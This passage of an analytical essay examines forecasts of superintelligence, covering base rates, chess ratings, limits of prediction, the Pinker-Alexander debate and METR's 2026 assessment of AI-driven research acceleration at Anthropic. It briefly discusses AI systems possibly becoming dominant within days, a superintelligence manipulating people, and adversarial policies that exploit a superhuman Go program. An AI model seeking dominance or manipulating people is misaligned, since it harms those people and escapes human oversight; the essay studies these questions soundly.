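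Philosophers call the general difficulty the reference class problem. Every event belongs to many classes, and the frequency of an outcome can differ between them. A sixty-year-old who smokes and runs marathons belongs to the classes of sixty-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners, which have different death rates. An insurer with enough records can look at sixty-year-old smokers who run marathons. Members of a narrower class are more similar to the case at hand, but there are fewer of them.

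Narrowing the reference class for superintelligence soon leaves it empty. A broad class, such as technologies that a scientific field tried to build, has many members, but most are quite unlike AI. A class limited to technologies that could do the research needed to improve themselves has no members. Frequencies can't determine where to stop between the two, so the forecaster has to judge which similarities matter, and that judgement is a claim about causes. The outside view therefore depends partly on the inside view. For instance, Davidson's choice between counting years and counting computing power was a choice between theories of what drives AI progress.

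This is why Yudkowsky complained about "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's analogy with its own. Freitas-Groff replies that some reference classes are more plausible than others, that the spread of the results can still suggest a reasonable range, and that we can at least see which class a very high or low estimate depends on.

The last point is right, and the estimates for extinction illustrate it. The claim about the spread is weaker, because the classes are the ones that a researcher thought of and could find data for, not a random sample. Davidson admits that he chose his four because he could get some sort of number from them, not because they were the most relevant to AGI. Adding ten classes of minor inventions would narrow the spread and lower the average without adding any knowledge about AI.

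### What a base rate can still do

Despite these weaknesses, base rates give some reason to doubt anyone who is nearly certain either way. Davidson got a chance of AGI by 2036 as low as 0.2% only by counting from 5000 BC, on the theory that people have always tried to automate their work, and by giving a year in ancient Egypt the same weight as a year now. When he gave less weight to years with less technological progress, most of the estimates rose to between 1% and 7%. Nothing in his four classes supports a 90% chance. Someone may have good grounds for that estimate, but they must come from evidence about AI itself.

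We can also use a base rate to work out how strong that evidence has to be. We convert the probability to odds and multiply by how many times more likely the evidence would be if AGI were coming by 2036 than if it were not. Davidson's current 4.6% equals odds of about 1 to 21. Raising the probability to 50% would therefore require evidence about 21 times more likely if AGI were coming by then, and raising it to 90% would require evidence about 190 times more likely.

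| Starting probability | After evidence 20 times likelier if AGI is coming |
|---|---|
| 1% | 17% |
| 4.6% | 49% |
| 18% | 81% |

The starting probabilities at the top and bottom of the table are the ends of Davidson's range, so two people who agreed about the evidence could still end up at 17% and 81%. They would probably disagree about the evidence too, because nobody can count how often progress like today's has led to AGI. Someone who used the growth of computing power to choose a base rate also can't count the same growth again as evidence.

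So a base rate is more useful for examining an argument than for settling it. If two people's forecasts differ because one starts at 1% and the other at 18%, they should discuss how hard AGI looked in 1956, but if they start from the same rate, they should discuss what present systems can do.

### How to tell which class is better

Researchers could settle part of this by testing the reference classes on older technologies. Davidson suggests listing what people in 1920 thought would be the big developments of the twentieth century, and checking how well his method would have predicted them. The list would have to come from documents of the time, so that it included developments that never happened. A researcher could then use each reference class to estimate the probability that each item would arrive by a certain date, and compare how accurate the estimates were. If ambitious research fields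 gave much better predictions than transformative inventions, that would be a good reason to prefer that class for AGI.

The history of AI could help decide what to count as a trial. If computing power is what matters, past milestones should have arrived at a fairly even rate per doubling of computing power, even in periods when the doublings came much faster. If the rate was steadier per year, or per doubling of research effort, that would be the better unit. Someone would need to choose the milestones before looking at their dates, because it is easy to remember the ones that fit.

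The best way to improve the base rate for sudden jumps would be to repeat AI Impacts' study on technologies chosen at random. This would replace the upper bound with an actual frequency. It could also test whether jumps are more common in fields where a single idea can make a large difference, as some people expect it can in AI. The two readings of economic history are harder to test against each other. One predicts a gradual rise in growth and the other a long plateau followed by a leap, but it could take decades to see which happens.

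The species analogy can hardly be tested this way, because humans are the only species that has gained so large an advantage over all the others. People can only ask whether the causes are similar, for example whether AI systems would compete with us for the same resources. Even if a class of past research projects predicted a century of inventions well, the Lucas critique would still apply to it once AI systems did most of the research.

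## What can be known about a mind above the human range

Vinge claimed that nobody can foresee events after a superhuman mind arrives, and a simple argument supports part of this claim. A chess player who could always predict a stronger opponent's next move could play those moves in their own games and be just as strong. So we can't predict in detail how a mind much better than ours at something will do it. Vinge said that the science-fiction editor John W. Campbell once turned down his idea for a story about a superhuman mind because neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

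Yudkowsky replied in blog posts in 2008 that people can often predict an outcome without predicting the actions that lead to it. If a friend drives you to the airport in an unfamiliar city, you may not know each turn the car will take, but you can be fairly confident it will end up at the airport. An amateur playing Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, can expect to lose without being able to predict his moves. A random player's moves would be just as hard to predict, but the amateur would expect to win. The expectations differ because the amateur knows that Kasparov is trying to win and is very good at it.

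### What a chess rating can predict

Chess players can put a number on this kind of prediction. The physicist Arpad Elo designed a rating system in which the stronger player's expected score depends only on D, the difference between the two ratings:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. If D is 400, the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.1, or about 91%. Over a hundred games, that player might win 85, draw 12 and lose 3, for a total of 91 points. The weaker player can predict that total quite accurately and still have little idea what the stronger player's next move will be.

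The formula also works for players who have never met. A 200-point advantage gives odds of about 3.2 to 1. If Anna is 200 points above Ben and Ben is 200 above Carla, the odds multiply to 10 to 1, which is what the formula gives for a 400-point gap. So a forecaster can work out how Anna would do against Carla from their games against other people. A forecast about superintelligence would need a similar method, because nobody has faced such an opponent.

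But chess makes this inference unusually easy. Both players know that the stronger one wants checkmate, whereas we might not know what a superintelligence wanted, and could then predict only that it would tend to achieve its goal. Chess also has fixed rules and equal starting pieces, and nothing off the board affects the result. In the real world, luck matters, either side can do something nobody had thought of, and unequal resources can offset a difference in skill. Even Kasparov would struggle against a good club player if he started without his queen.

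Ratings also summarise past results, and a superintelligence has none. Chess programs already present a mild form of this problem. The best are rated about 3,600 on lists that cover games between programs, some 700 points above the highest rating any person has reached. Under the rating formula, that gap implies an expected score of about 98% against that person, but the two sets of ratings come from largely separate groups of players, so the true gap is uncertain.

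Yudkowsky's reply therefore rebuts the claim that we can know nothing about a superior mind. It is less useful for forecasting, because it requires us to know already that the mind is better at the task. Someone who defines superintelligence as better than people at everything, and then predicts that it would beat us at military planning, has mostly repeated the definition. They still need to show that someone could build such a system, and that skill decides wars as reliably as chess games.

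### What more thinking cannot buy

Skill matters less when the world limits what any mind could do. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, consider a mind with unlimited computing power and memory that must still obey the laws of physics. Any limit on this mind would apply to weaker ones too. Their main example is chaos, in which small errors grow exponentially. Weather simulations are useful for several days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on local climate records.

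Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely would add only ten days to the useful forecast, because 2^10 is about a thousand. Measuring it a million times more precisely would add twenty. Even this slow improvement has to stop eventually, since quantum uncertainty rules out perfect measurements.

Commenters on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* replied that a mind can often get what it wants without such predictions. People prepare for whatever weather comes, and a good pinball player keeps the ball where they can control it. One commenter added that chaotic systems are easy to steer, because a tiny push in the right place has large effects. Others answered that the steering has to continue, since the system otherwise soon drifts off course. Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain might make people harder to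 manipulate. This could well be true of controlling someone precisely for years, but con artists do a lot of damage without predicting anyone's exact thoughts.

Missing information is another limit. If two theories fit all the existing data equally well, no amount of thinking will show which is true, so someone has to run an experiment. A drug trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes five years. A better mind could pick more promising drugs, learn more from each trial, or find an early sign that reliably predicts survival. It would probably need fewer trials than we do, but nobody knows how many fewer.

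Some problems need no experiments but still take too much computation to solve. Trying every possible 128-bit encryption key at a billion billion guesses a second would take about ten trillion years. Intelligence doesn't help with the guessing unless the cipher has a flaw, though it might help in tricking someone into handing over the key. But a problem that is hard in general can sometimes be solved in a particular case. Nobody knows a fast method that always finds the shortest route through a large number of points, but in 2006 researchers found the shortest route through one set of 85,900 points and proved it was the shortest.

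Finally, a task may leave little room for improvement. No mind could do better than draw against a careful player at noughts and crosses. Chess may be nearing a similar limit, because the strongest programs draw so often from the normal starting position that organisers of computer tournaments make them start from positions that favour one side.

### How close people are to the limits

We can't infer from this how near people already are to these limits. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post imagined an AI equivalent to ten trillion unusually clever people working together at a hundred times human speed. Such an AI would be far more capable than we are, though nowhere near omniscient.

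Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, approaches the question through research on human experts. He cites the psychologist James Shanteau, who listed professions in which experienced people perform well, such as weather forecasting, chess and accountancy, and others in which they perform badly, such as clinical psychology, stockbroking and intelligence analysis. Unlike weather forecasters, intelligence analysts may face a new kind of puzzle each time and never find out the answer.

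Feedback helps people learn only when events follow stable patterns. Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein concluded that experts develop good intuition only where such patterns exist, and that there are almost none in long-term political forecasting. To illustrate, they asked how different the twentieth century would have been if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

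We might therefore expect AI to surpass people most easily in fields with stable patterns and quick feedback. But we can't conclude that a field is unpredictable just because human experts do badly in it. Sotala describes a forecasting contest on world events in which the best participants predicted 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted 100 days ahead. Anyone who had studied only the others would have underestimated how far ahead such events can be predicted.

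Sotala concluded that the limits to prediction do not constrain AI much in practice, and that it remained plausible that AI systems could become dominant within days or weeks. His evidence supports the first conclusion better than the second. He reached the second mainly because he found no useful minimum for how long AI would take to become superhuman. That is a reason not to rule out a very fast transition, but we can't estimate its probability from it.

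### Is intelligence one quantity?

People disagree about what "more intelligent" means, though this section has so far taken the meaning for granted. In autumn 2026, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, argued about whether it means anything we can extrapolate. Alexander had challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI, and Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined to debate on stage but offered his arguments in writing.

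In a passage that Alexander quotes in his reply, Pinker objects to treating intelligence as an amount of power that increases from animals to dull people, clever people and then superintelligence. He thinks that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* (Aaronson, 2022), he had similarly compared superintelligence to a comic-book superpower, which anyone can imagine without knowing of a mechanism that could produce it. If he is right, there may be no single trend in "intelligence" to extend, only separate trends in separate skills.

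Alexander answers that he needs no theory of intelligence. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and the process that produced it will produce GPT-7 and its successors. He accepts that progress will level off at some point, but sees no good reason to expect that just below human level. Present systems are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. If they keep improving, he expects them to overtake us even at the tasks they do worst.

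Alexander also cites evidence that abilities rise together. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor g. Researchers have found similar factors in animals. He reports that Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found a single factor that explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' benchmark scores. This is good evidence that abilities have risen together so far, but it does not show that intelligence is a single thing. Newer models have had more computing power and more data, which could improve many separate skills at once, just as children's shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age.

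Alexander's best reply to Pinker borrows from a 2017 spoof by Garfinkel and colleagues, which argued that machines can never be larger than humans because objects can be tall, wide or heavy, and so there is no single quantity called size. But a cruise ship is larger than a person on all of these measures. Likewise, a system that beat people at every task would be more intelligent than we are, whether or not intelligence is a single quantity. This defends the concept of superintelligence, but it does not show that anyone will build such a system.

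The record so far also favours Alexander. In 2022, Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, pointed out that they could not reliably add one trophy to two. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures. Pinker doubted it, but they did. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports that Pinker now admits he underestimated how capable language models would become.

*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, an essay in the newsletter *Notes from the Circus*, makes a narrower objection. A forecaster who extends a line needs a scale on which equal steps represent equal amounts, and nobody has shown that intelligence has one. The essay criticises Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for comparing GPT-2 to a preschool child and GPT-4 to a clever high-school student, as if school years were equal distances along a single line.

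Alexander's main claim holds despite this objection. To say that AI will eventually beat people at every task, he only needs to tell which of two performances is better. But forecasting when this will happen, or by how much AI will then exceed us, requires a scale. Alexander's point about levelling off also doesn't establish how far AI will go. If nobody knows where progress will flatten, it might flatten only slightly above the best humans, which would not count as superintelligence.

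In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) continued the argument in November. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical letter to both men, Robbins (2026) asked "Smarter at what?" about any machine that is supposed to be smarter than us.

We can learn something about such a mind from its mathematics. *AI #189*, an issue of TheZvi's weekly newsletter, reported that in October OpenAI published solutions to 90 of the top 500 open mathematical problems. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI system Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* described the claim as unverified. A few days later, TheZvi's *AI #196* treated it as established and reported that Anthropic had shortened the proof from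 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The same issue called AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing.

Both Pinker and Alexander could have expected this combination. Mathematicians can check a proof without running an experiment, so a system's success in mathematics is weak evidence that it would succeed in medicine or politics. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that a system that fails at something obvious may still have outstanding general intelligence, and that excelling at an IQ test may not indicate broad abilities.

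### What our own existence shows

People also use evolution to estimate how hard intelligence is to build, but Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom explain in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) why this argument is weaker than it seems. The argument from evolution is that natural selection produced human minds without foresight, so engineers who can plan ahead should be able to produce something similar.

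Whether intelligent life evolves on one suitable planet in ten or one in a billion, it will evolve somewhere in a large enough universe, and everyone who asks how often it evolves will live on a planet where it did. We would therefore find ourselves here even if intelligence were extraordinarily hard to evolve. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

Some philosophers reject this reasoning because they think we should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, a rule called the self-indication assumption. In this example, the rule would multiply the odds in favour of the one-planet-in-ten hypothesis by a hundred million. How much we can learn from our existence about building AI therefore depends partly on an unsettled question about probability.

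Shulman and Bostrom also look at evidence that is less distorted by this selection effect. Crows and octopuses can solve quite difficult problems, although their ancestors separated from ours hundreds of millions of years ago. Humans could have evolved even if these animals had not become intelligent, so their abilities suggest that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to moderate intelligence without extraordinary luck. But only our lineage took the remaining steps to human intelligence, so the selection effect still applies to those steps, and no animal has become more intelligent than humans.

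### Machines that already outplay us

The nearest thing to a mind above the human range is a program that beats everyone at one task, and some of these programs have had surprising weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to exploit KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than any person. The attacker won more than 97% of its games. It did not play Go especially well, but it could lead KataGo into serious blunders, and human experts learned to do the same. In 2024, some of the same researchers tested three defences, and newly trained attackers beat all of them.

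Nobody could have predicted from KataGo's rating that weaker players would beat it. Elo's formula assumes that a player who beats strong opponents will also beat weaker ones, an assumption that can fail when an opponent has studied a particular system's flaws. If these flaws become rare as programs improve, we can be more confident that a superior mind would usually win. If they persist, people might still be able to beat a system that is better than them at almost everything else.

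Games with a handicap can show how much skill makes up for a lack of resources. In 2020, the grandmaster David Smerdon won 5–1 against Komodo, one of the best chess programs of the time, when it started each game without a knight. Later programs, trained for such handicaps, have beaten grandmasters in fast games. So the 2020 match underestimated what a stronger program could do from the same position. Researchers could run similar tests using negotiations or business simulations, giving the AI system less money or information than its human opponents. If each improvement in the system let it overcome a larger handicap, that would be evidence against the idea that the returns to intelligence soon flatten.

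Forecasting contests could show whether people are close to the limits of prediction. If AI systems learned to predict political events years ahead, Kahneman and Klein would have been wrong to call the task impossible. If very different systems all stopped improving at about the same forecasting range, even with much more computing power and data, that range would probably be close to a real limit.

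A company could test whether intelligence is one quantity by giving a model extra training in mathematics alone and checking whether it improved at writing or medical diagnosis. Large gains in unrelated subjects would support Alexander's view, and gains confined to mathematics would support Pinker's. Comparing successive commercial models cannot distinguish between the two views, because companies usually improve training in many subjects at once.

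## Whether AI is already accelerating its own development

If AI is already speeding up AI research, the effect might appear in companies' records well before any system surpasses people at everything. The fullest evidence so far comes from Anthropic, which let outside researchers examine its internal data in 2026.

The evidence bears on three separate claims that people often conflate: that AI progress has become faster, that AI is the cause, and that AI will keep speeding up its own development even without more staff and chips. Progress could become faster just because a company hired more researchers. Even if AI doubled the pace of research for a few years, it could then make less difference because the remaining ideas were too hard to find.

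### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The main source is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and saw data on computing power, headcount, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

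The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score so that analysts can compare old and new models. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), by a LessWrong user, puts the later trend at about 29 points a year, which implies roughly 15 points a year before October 2025.

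The interval does not account for every choice an analyst has to make. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative choices. METR tried using different statistical methods and benchmarks and leaving out certain models, and the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez says that almost every version still gave an estimate of around two.

In METR's headline conclusion, most of the staff on the project judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. They based this judgement on the AECI trend, private evidence and interviews, and some of their colleagues disagreed. The range of 1.3 to 3 is therefore a judgement, not a calculated confidence interval. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can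 grade.

METR estimates that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, though it says this is a guess. Its argument rests partly on ruling out other causes. METR had thought a large acceleration unlikely, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on computing power, so some other input would have to grow remarkably fast. It then became confident that training compute, the computing power used to train models, had not started to grow faster. Rodriguez explains that a hiring spree, a store of new data or one big breakthrough could have started the acceleration but, unlike growing use of AI, could not account for how long it had lasted. The timing also fits, since progress sped up around the time Claude became good enough to write code by itself for hours.

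The 80% is AI's share of the acceleration, not its share of the research. If the pace has doubled and the effects of the different causes add together, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and with the other causes alone Anthropic would now be improving its models 1.2 times as fast as before. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, although there were some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Researchers were also using AI before October 2025, so its total contribution may be larger than its share of the acceleration.

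### What outsiders cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

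Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended this decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would risk showing others how to go faster. This concern is reasonable and will persist, because the evidence that best shows how the loop works would also help a competitor most. Other companies will have the same reason to withhold theirs.

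An outsider can redraw the AECI chart and dispute its slope, but cannot recalculate the 80% or judge whether METR overlooked another cause. Even full access might not settle these questions, since METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Rodriguez cites the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who points out that the AECI trend was just the part of the evidence that Anthropic left in, and that METR had other, more important reasons for its conclusion. Finding a flaw in the chart therefore would not refute METR's conclusion, though METR's supporters cannot show anyone the stronger evidence for it.

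There is some reason not to rely on Anthropic's own summaries of how much AI speeds up its research. Its safety policy commits it to extra precautions once AI speeds up that research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its August public risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two and a statement that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

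The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either figure, so these data could not show whether Anthropic had crossed the line. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since stated, in a filing for its public offering, that it has. Anthropic based this claim on the current pace and on what it expects from its next models. The claim is only partly independent of METR's finding, since both draw on Anthropic's internal data. Anthropic also had mixed incentives, because fast progress may attract investors but crossing the line obliges it to pay for better security. McCandlish has promised a separate report with Anthropic's own analysis.

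### Has progress become faster?

METR's estimate of 1.9 came from comparing Anthropic with its own past. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, which would make the comparison with rivals misleading instead. Rodriguez adds that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked this with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but was convinced by it.

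An unusually large model can also make a trend look steeper than it is. Suppose scores normally rise by 15 points a year, and a company trains a much bigger model than usual, which gains 7 extra points from its size alone. Scores would rise by 22 points that year, and progress would appear to be about 1.5 times as fast. If the company could not increase the size by as much again, the next year's rise would return to 15 points.

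Claude Mythos, the first of a larger line of Anthropic models, may have had this effect. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggested that a larger training run might explain its high scores, since its price was about five times higher. He thought the result could also be a fluke, or that Anthropic had caught up after lagging behind. According to Rodriguez, Ord estimates that after allowing for a one-off jump at Mythos, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a jump plus a trend 1.63 times as steep fits the data quite well, but a jump alone does not.

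METR's finding about training compute is only partial evidence against this explanation. The company could have used an unusually large share of its computing power on one model while the total grew at its usual rate over several years. METR has seen the internal figures that would show whether this happened, but outsiders have not.

The newest models strongly influence the estimate. TheZvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had estimated the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, and at about 1.7 in its documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate of 1.9 includes later models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October. dprkay suspects from their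 dates that some of the unreleased models are versions of ones already on the chart. If so, these points are not independent and add less evidence than the same number of independent points would.

The benchmarks could overstate or understate progress. Companies can most easily train AI systems on tasks with checkable answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. But Rodriguez cites METR's observation that improvement on mathematics tests has not sped up much, even as AI systems solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

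It is fairly clear that Anthropic's progress on benchmarks has sped up, but less certain by how much: 1.4 and 1.9 are both reasonable readings of the public data. The evidence that the whole industry has sped up since 2025 is weaker, because much of the acceleration in the chart for all developers happened earlier.

### Was AI the cause?

That earlier acceleration came in 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to four measures of capability and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models.

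nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment thread that began in 2024, uses this history to offer a rival explanation of METR's finding. Most of the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI, whose progress on the public Epoch index became about twice as fast. Nobody credited coding agents, AI systems that write and test software by themselves, because they were still too weak. Anthropic's progress did not speed up then. It did so in late 2025, again by a factor of about two, and again the trend looks roughly straight before and after the change. Anthropic may therefore have made the same improvement in training as OpenAI, only later. If AI assistance were the cause, one might expect OpenAI to have sped up a second time as its own agents improved, and nostalgebraist sees only one speed-up at each company.

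This is the most serious challenge to METR's 80%. OpenAI's faster pace lasted well after 2024, so a change in training methods can have long-lasting effects. This weakens the argument that only growing use of AI could explain why the acceleration continued. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but claims that AI accounts for most of the acceleration in October 2026. The training efficiency data that METR saw might show whether this is right, but the AECI chart cannot, because both explanations predict a steeper line.

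The available figures on how much AI companies use their own systems do not show whether AI is already accelerating its own development. Li and colleagues report that by mid-August, OpenAI measured 3.1 working days of agent activity for each working day of its human researchers. Its staff were also running more experiments and delegating more complex tasks. But OpenAI acknowledged that more computing power had become available over the same period and that people still directed the work. Three days of agent activity might also produce much less than three days of useful research, for example if the agents spend much of that time on ideas that no one would otherwise have thought worth trying.

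Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate AI's effect on researchers' output from the amount of code they produce. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day into its software as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa assumed the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and applied standard economic models in which code is one of several inputs to research. Every model implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output.

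Eight times as much code could mean much less than eight times as much research. For example, if research output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of one third, eight times as much code only doubles the output, because 8^(1/3) is 2. The result depends heavily on the exponent, and on whether AI-written code is longer than it needs to be. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Even if he is right, a researcher who does twice as much may still have to wait for chips to run experiments, so the company's overall progress might not double.

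### Why employees' own estimates are weak evidence

Anthropic's staff report far larger gains than any of these. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the company's most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express notes that this was double the figure staff gave a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity gain is different from the company's.

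The difference between personal gains and company-wide gains could be large enough to explain the whole gap. Suppose half of the time it takes to produce a better model goes on work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half goes on experiments that run no faster than before. The total time falls to 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54% of what it was, so progress is about 1.8 times as fast. Staff could therefore be right about how much faster their own work goes even if the company has not doubled its pace.

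But they may be wrong about their own work. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research, which relied in part on an earlier staff survey. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, the framing of its questions and how finely they distinguished between answers, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Outsiders could not check the survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* notes that Anthropic published only a summary of the results, and that its case relied substantially on non-public evidence.

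The best demonstration that people can misjudge how much AI speeds up their work is a randomised trial by METR (2025). Experienced programmers worked on open-source software they knew well, with AI tools for some tasks and without them for others. They thought the tools made them faster, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. The tools dated from early 2025 and were much weaker than today's, so the 19% figure is probably out of date. Their misjudgment is still relevant, because even experienced programmers doing familiar work were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

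Averages can also hide how much the answers vary. *wunan's Shortform* discusses an Anthropic document in which heavy users of a model reported a median speed-up of twofold and a mean of more than threefold. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large figures. Heavy users are also most likely to have found AI helpful, so their answers are weaker evidence about everyone else. wunan suspected that the reported gains were inflated, partly because of METR's trial.

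The rise in the reported figures may be more informative than their level. If people exaggerate by about the same factor each time, a doubling in their answers would reflect a real doubling in how much AI helps them. But nobody knows whether that factor is constant, and excitement about a new model could easily increase it.

### Would the loop sustain itself?

Even if AI helps a company double its pace of progress, the feedback loop of AI improving AI could still weaken over time. The growth equation predicts this if r, the returns to research effort, is below 1. Anthropic has been adding chips as well as AI labour, so a faster overall pace does not show what would happen if it added only AI labour.

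The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas doubt that AI's contribution to its own development is strong enough to cause an intelligence explosion, according to a summary on the economics blog Noahpinion. They accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. On this view, a company can speed up progress for a while by spending more on research, even if research isn't getting easier. They also estimated an economic model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

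Rising costs are good evidence that progress is not becoming easier, but they do not show that the loop must fade, since r can be above 1 even when ideas get harder to find. Past spending went mostly to human researchers and chips, so it is little evidence about AI systems that could do the research themselves.

In September, the technologist Ramez Naam made a similar case, which Noahpinion also describes. Naam argued that AI could automate only short pieces of the research process and that, because of diminishing returns, each gain in capability would speed up research less than the one before. Continued acceleration would therefore, in his view, require exponentially more computing power and money. He also saw no sign yet that progress was accelerating. METR's report has since weakened that last point, at least for Anthropic. It doesn't affect his argument about diminishing returns, because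 that argument concerns how long an acceleration can last.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the opposite. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, he argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at arithmetic to solving a famous problem within about three years. In both fields, he says, AI systems can practise thousands of times on problems with checkable answers. An automated researcher that works ten times as fast as a person, around the clock, would do about fifty times as much work each week.

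Patel's comparison is strongest for small, quick experiments. If researchers also have to test new methods in very large models, fifty times as much thinking would mostly leave more experiments waiting for the same chips.

METR looked for obstacles of this kind and found no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, computing power for experiments or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But METR changed its view of several obstacles as it received more information, and says it is not confident in its current view. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of the obstacles. Even if the finding is right, it doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, since progress could continue for a year at a constant pace. According to McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat, METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its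 own. If so, the loop still needs people for its most important steps and does not yet match the one the growth equation describes.

### How much data would reveal an explosion

In principle, an observer could detect an explosion from the timing of improvements alone. Li and colleagues calculated how many improvements this would take. In their model, each one raises A, the level of AI software, by the same proportion h, and the waits between them vary at random. Under steady exponential growth, the average wait stays the same. Under explosive growth, each improvement makes the next arrive slightly sooner on average. After each improvement, the natural logarithm of the arrival rate rises by:

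ℓ = (λ−β) · ln(1 + h)

A single short wait could be luck, so the observer has to record many of them. The number needed is approximately:

n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) · ℓ^(−2/3)

z depends on how often the observer is willing to be wrong. It is 1.645 for a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing a real explosion, which makes the first factor about 3.19.

With Chan and colleagues' central values, λ−β is 0.39. If each improvement adds 10% to A, ℓ is about 0.037, so each one makes the next arrive roughly 4% faster. The observer then needs about 29 improvements, by which time A has grown sixteenfold. If A initially grows fast enough to double in 4.5 months, the 29 improvements take about 11 months on average, and A reaches infinity in the model after about 17. Even an ideal observer therefore couldn't be reasonably sure until nearly two-thirds of that time had passed. The table applies the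 same formula to other values.

| λ−β | Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time needed | Average time until infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 1% | 130 | 7 months | 17 months |
| 0.39 | 10% | 29 | 11 months | 17 months |
| 0.1 | 1% | 320 | 18 months | 65 months |
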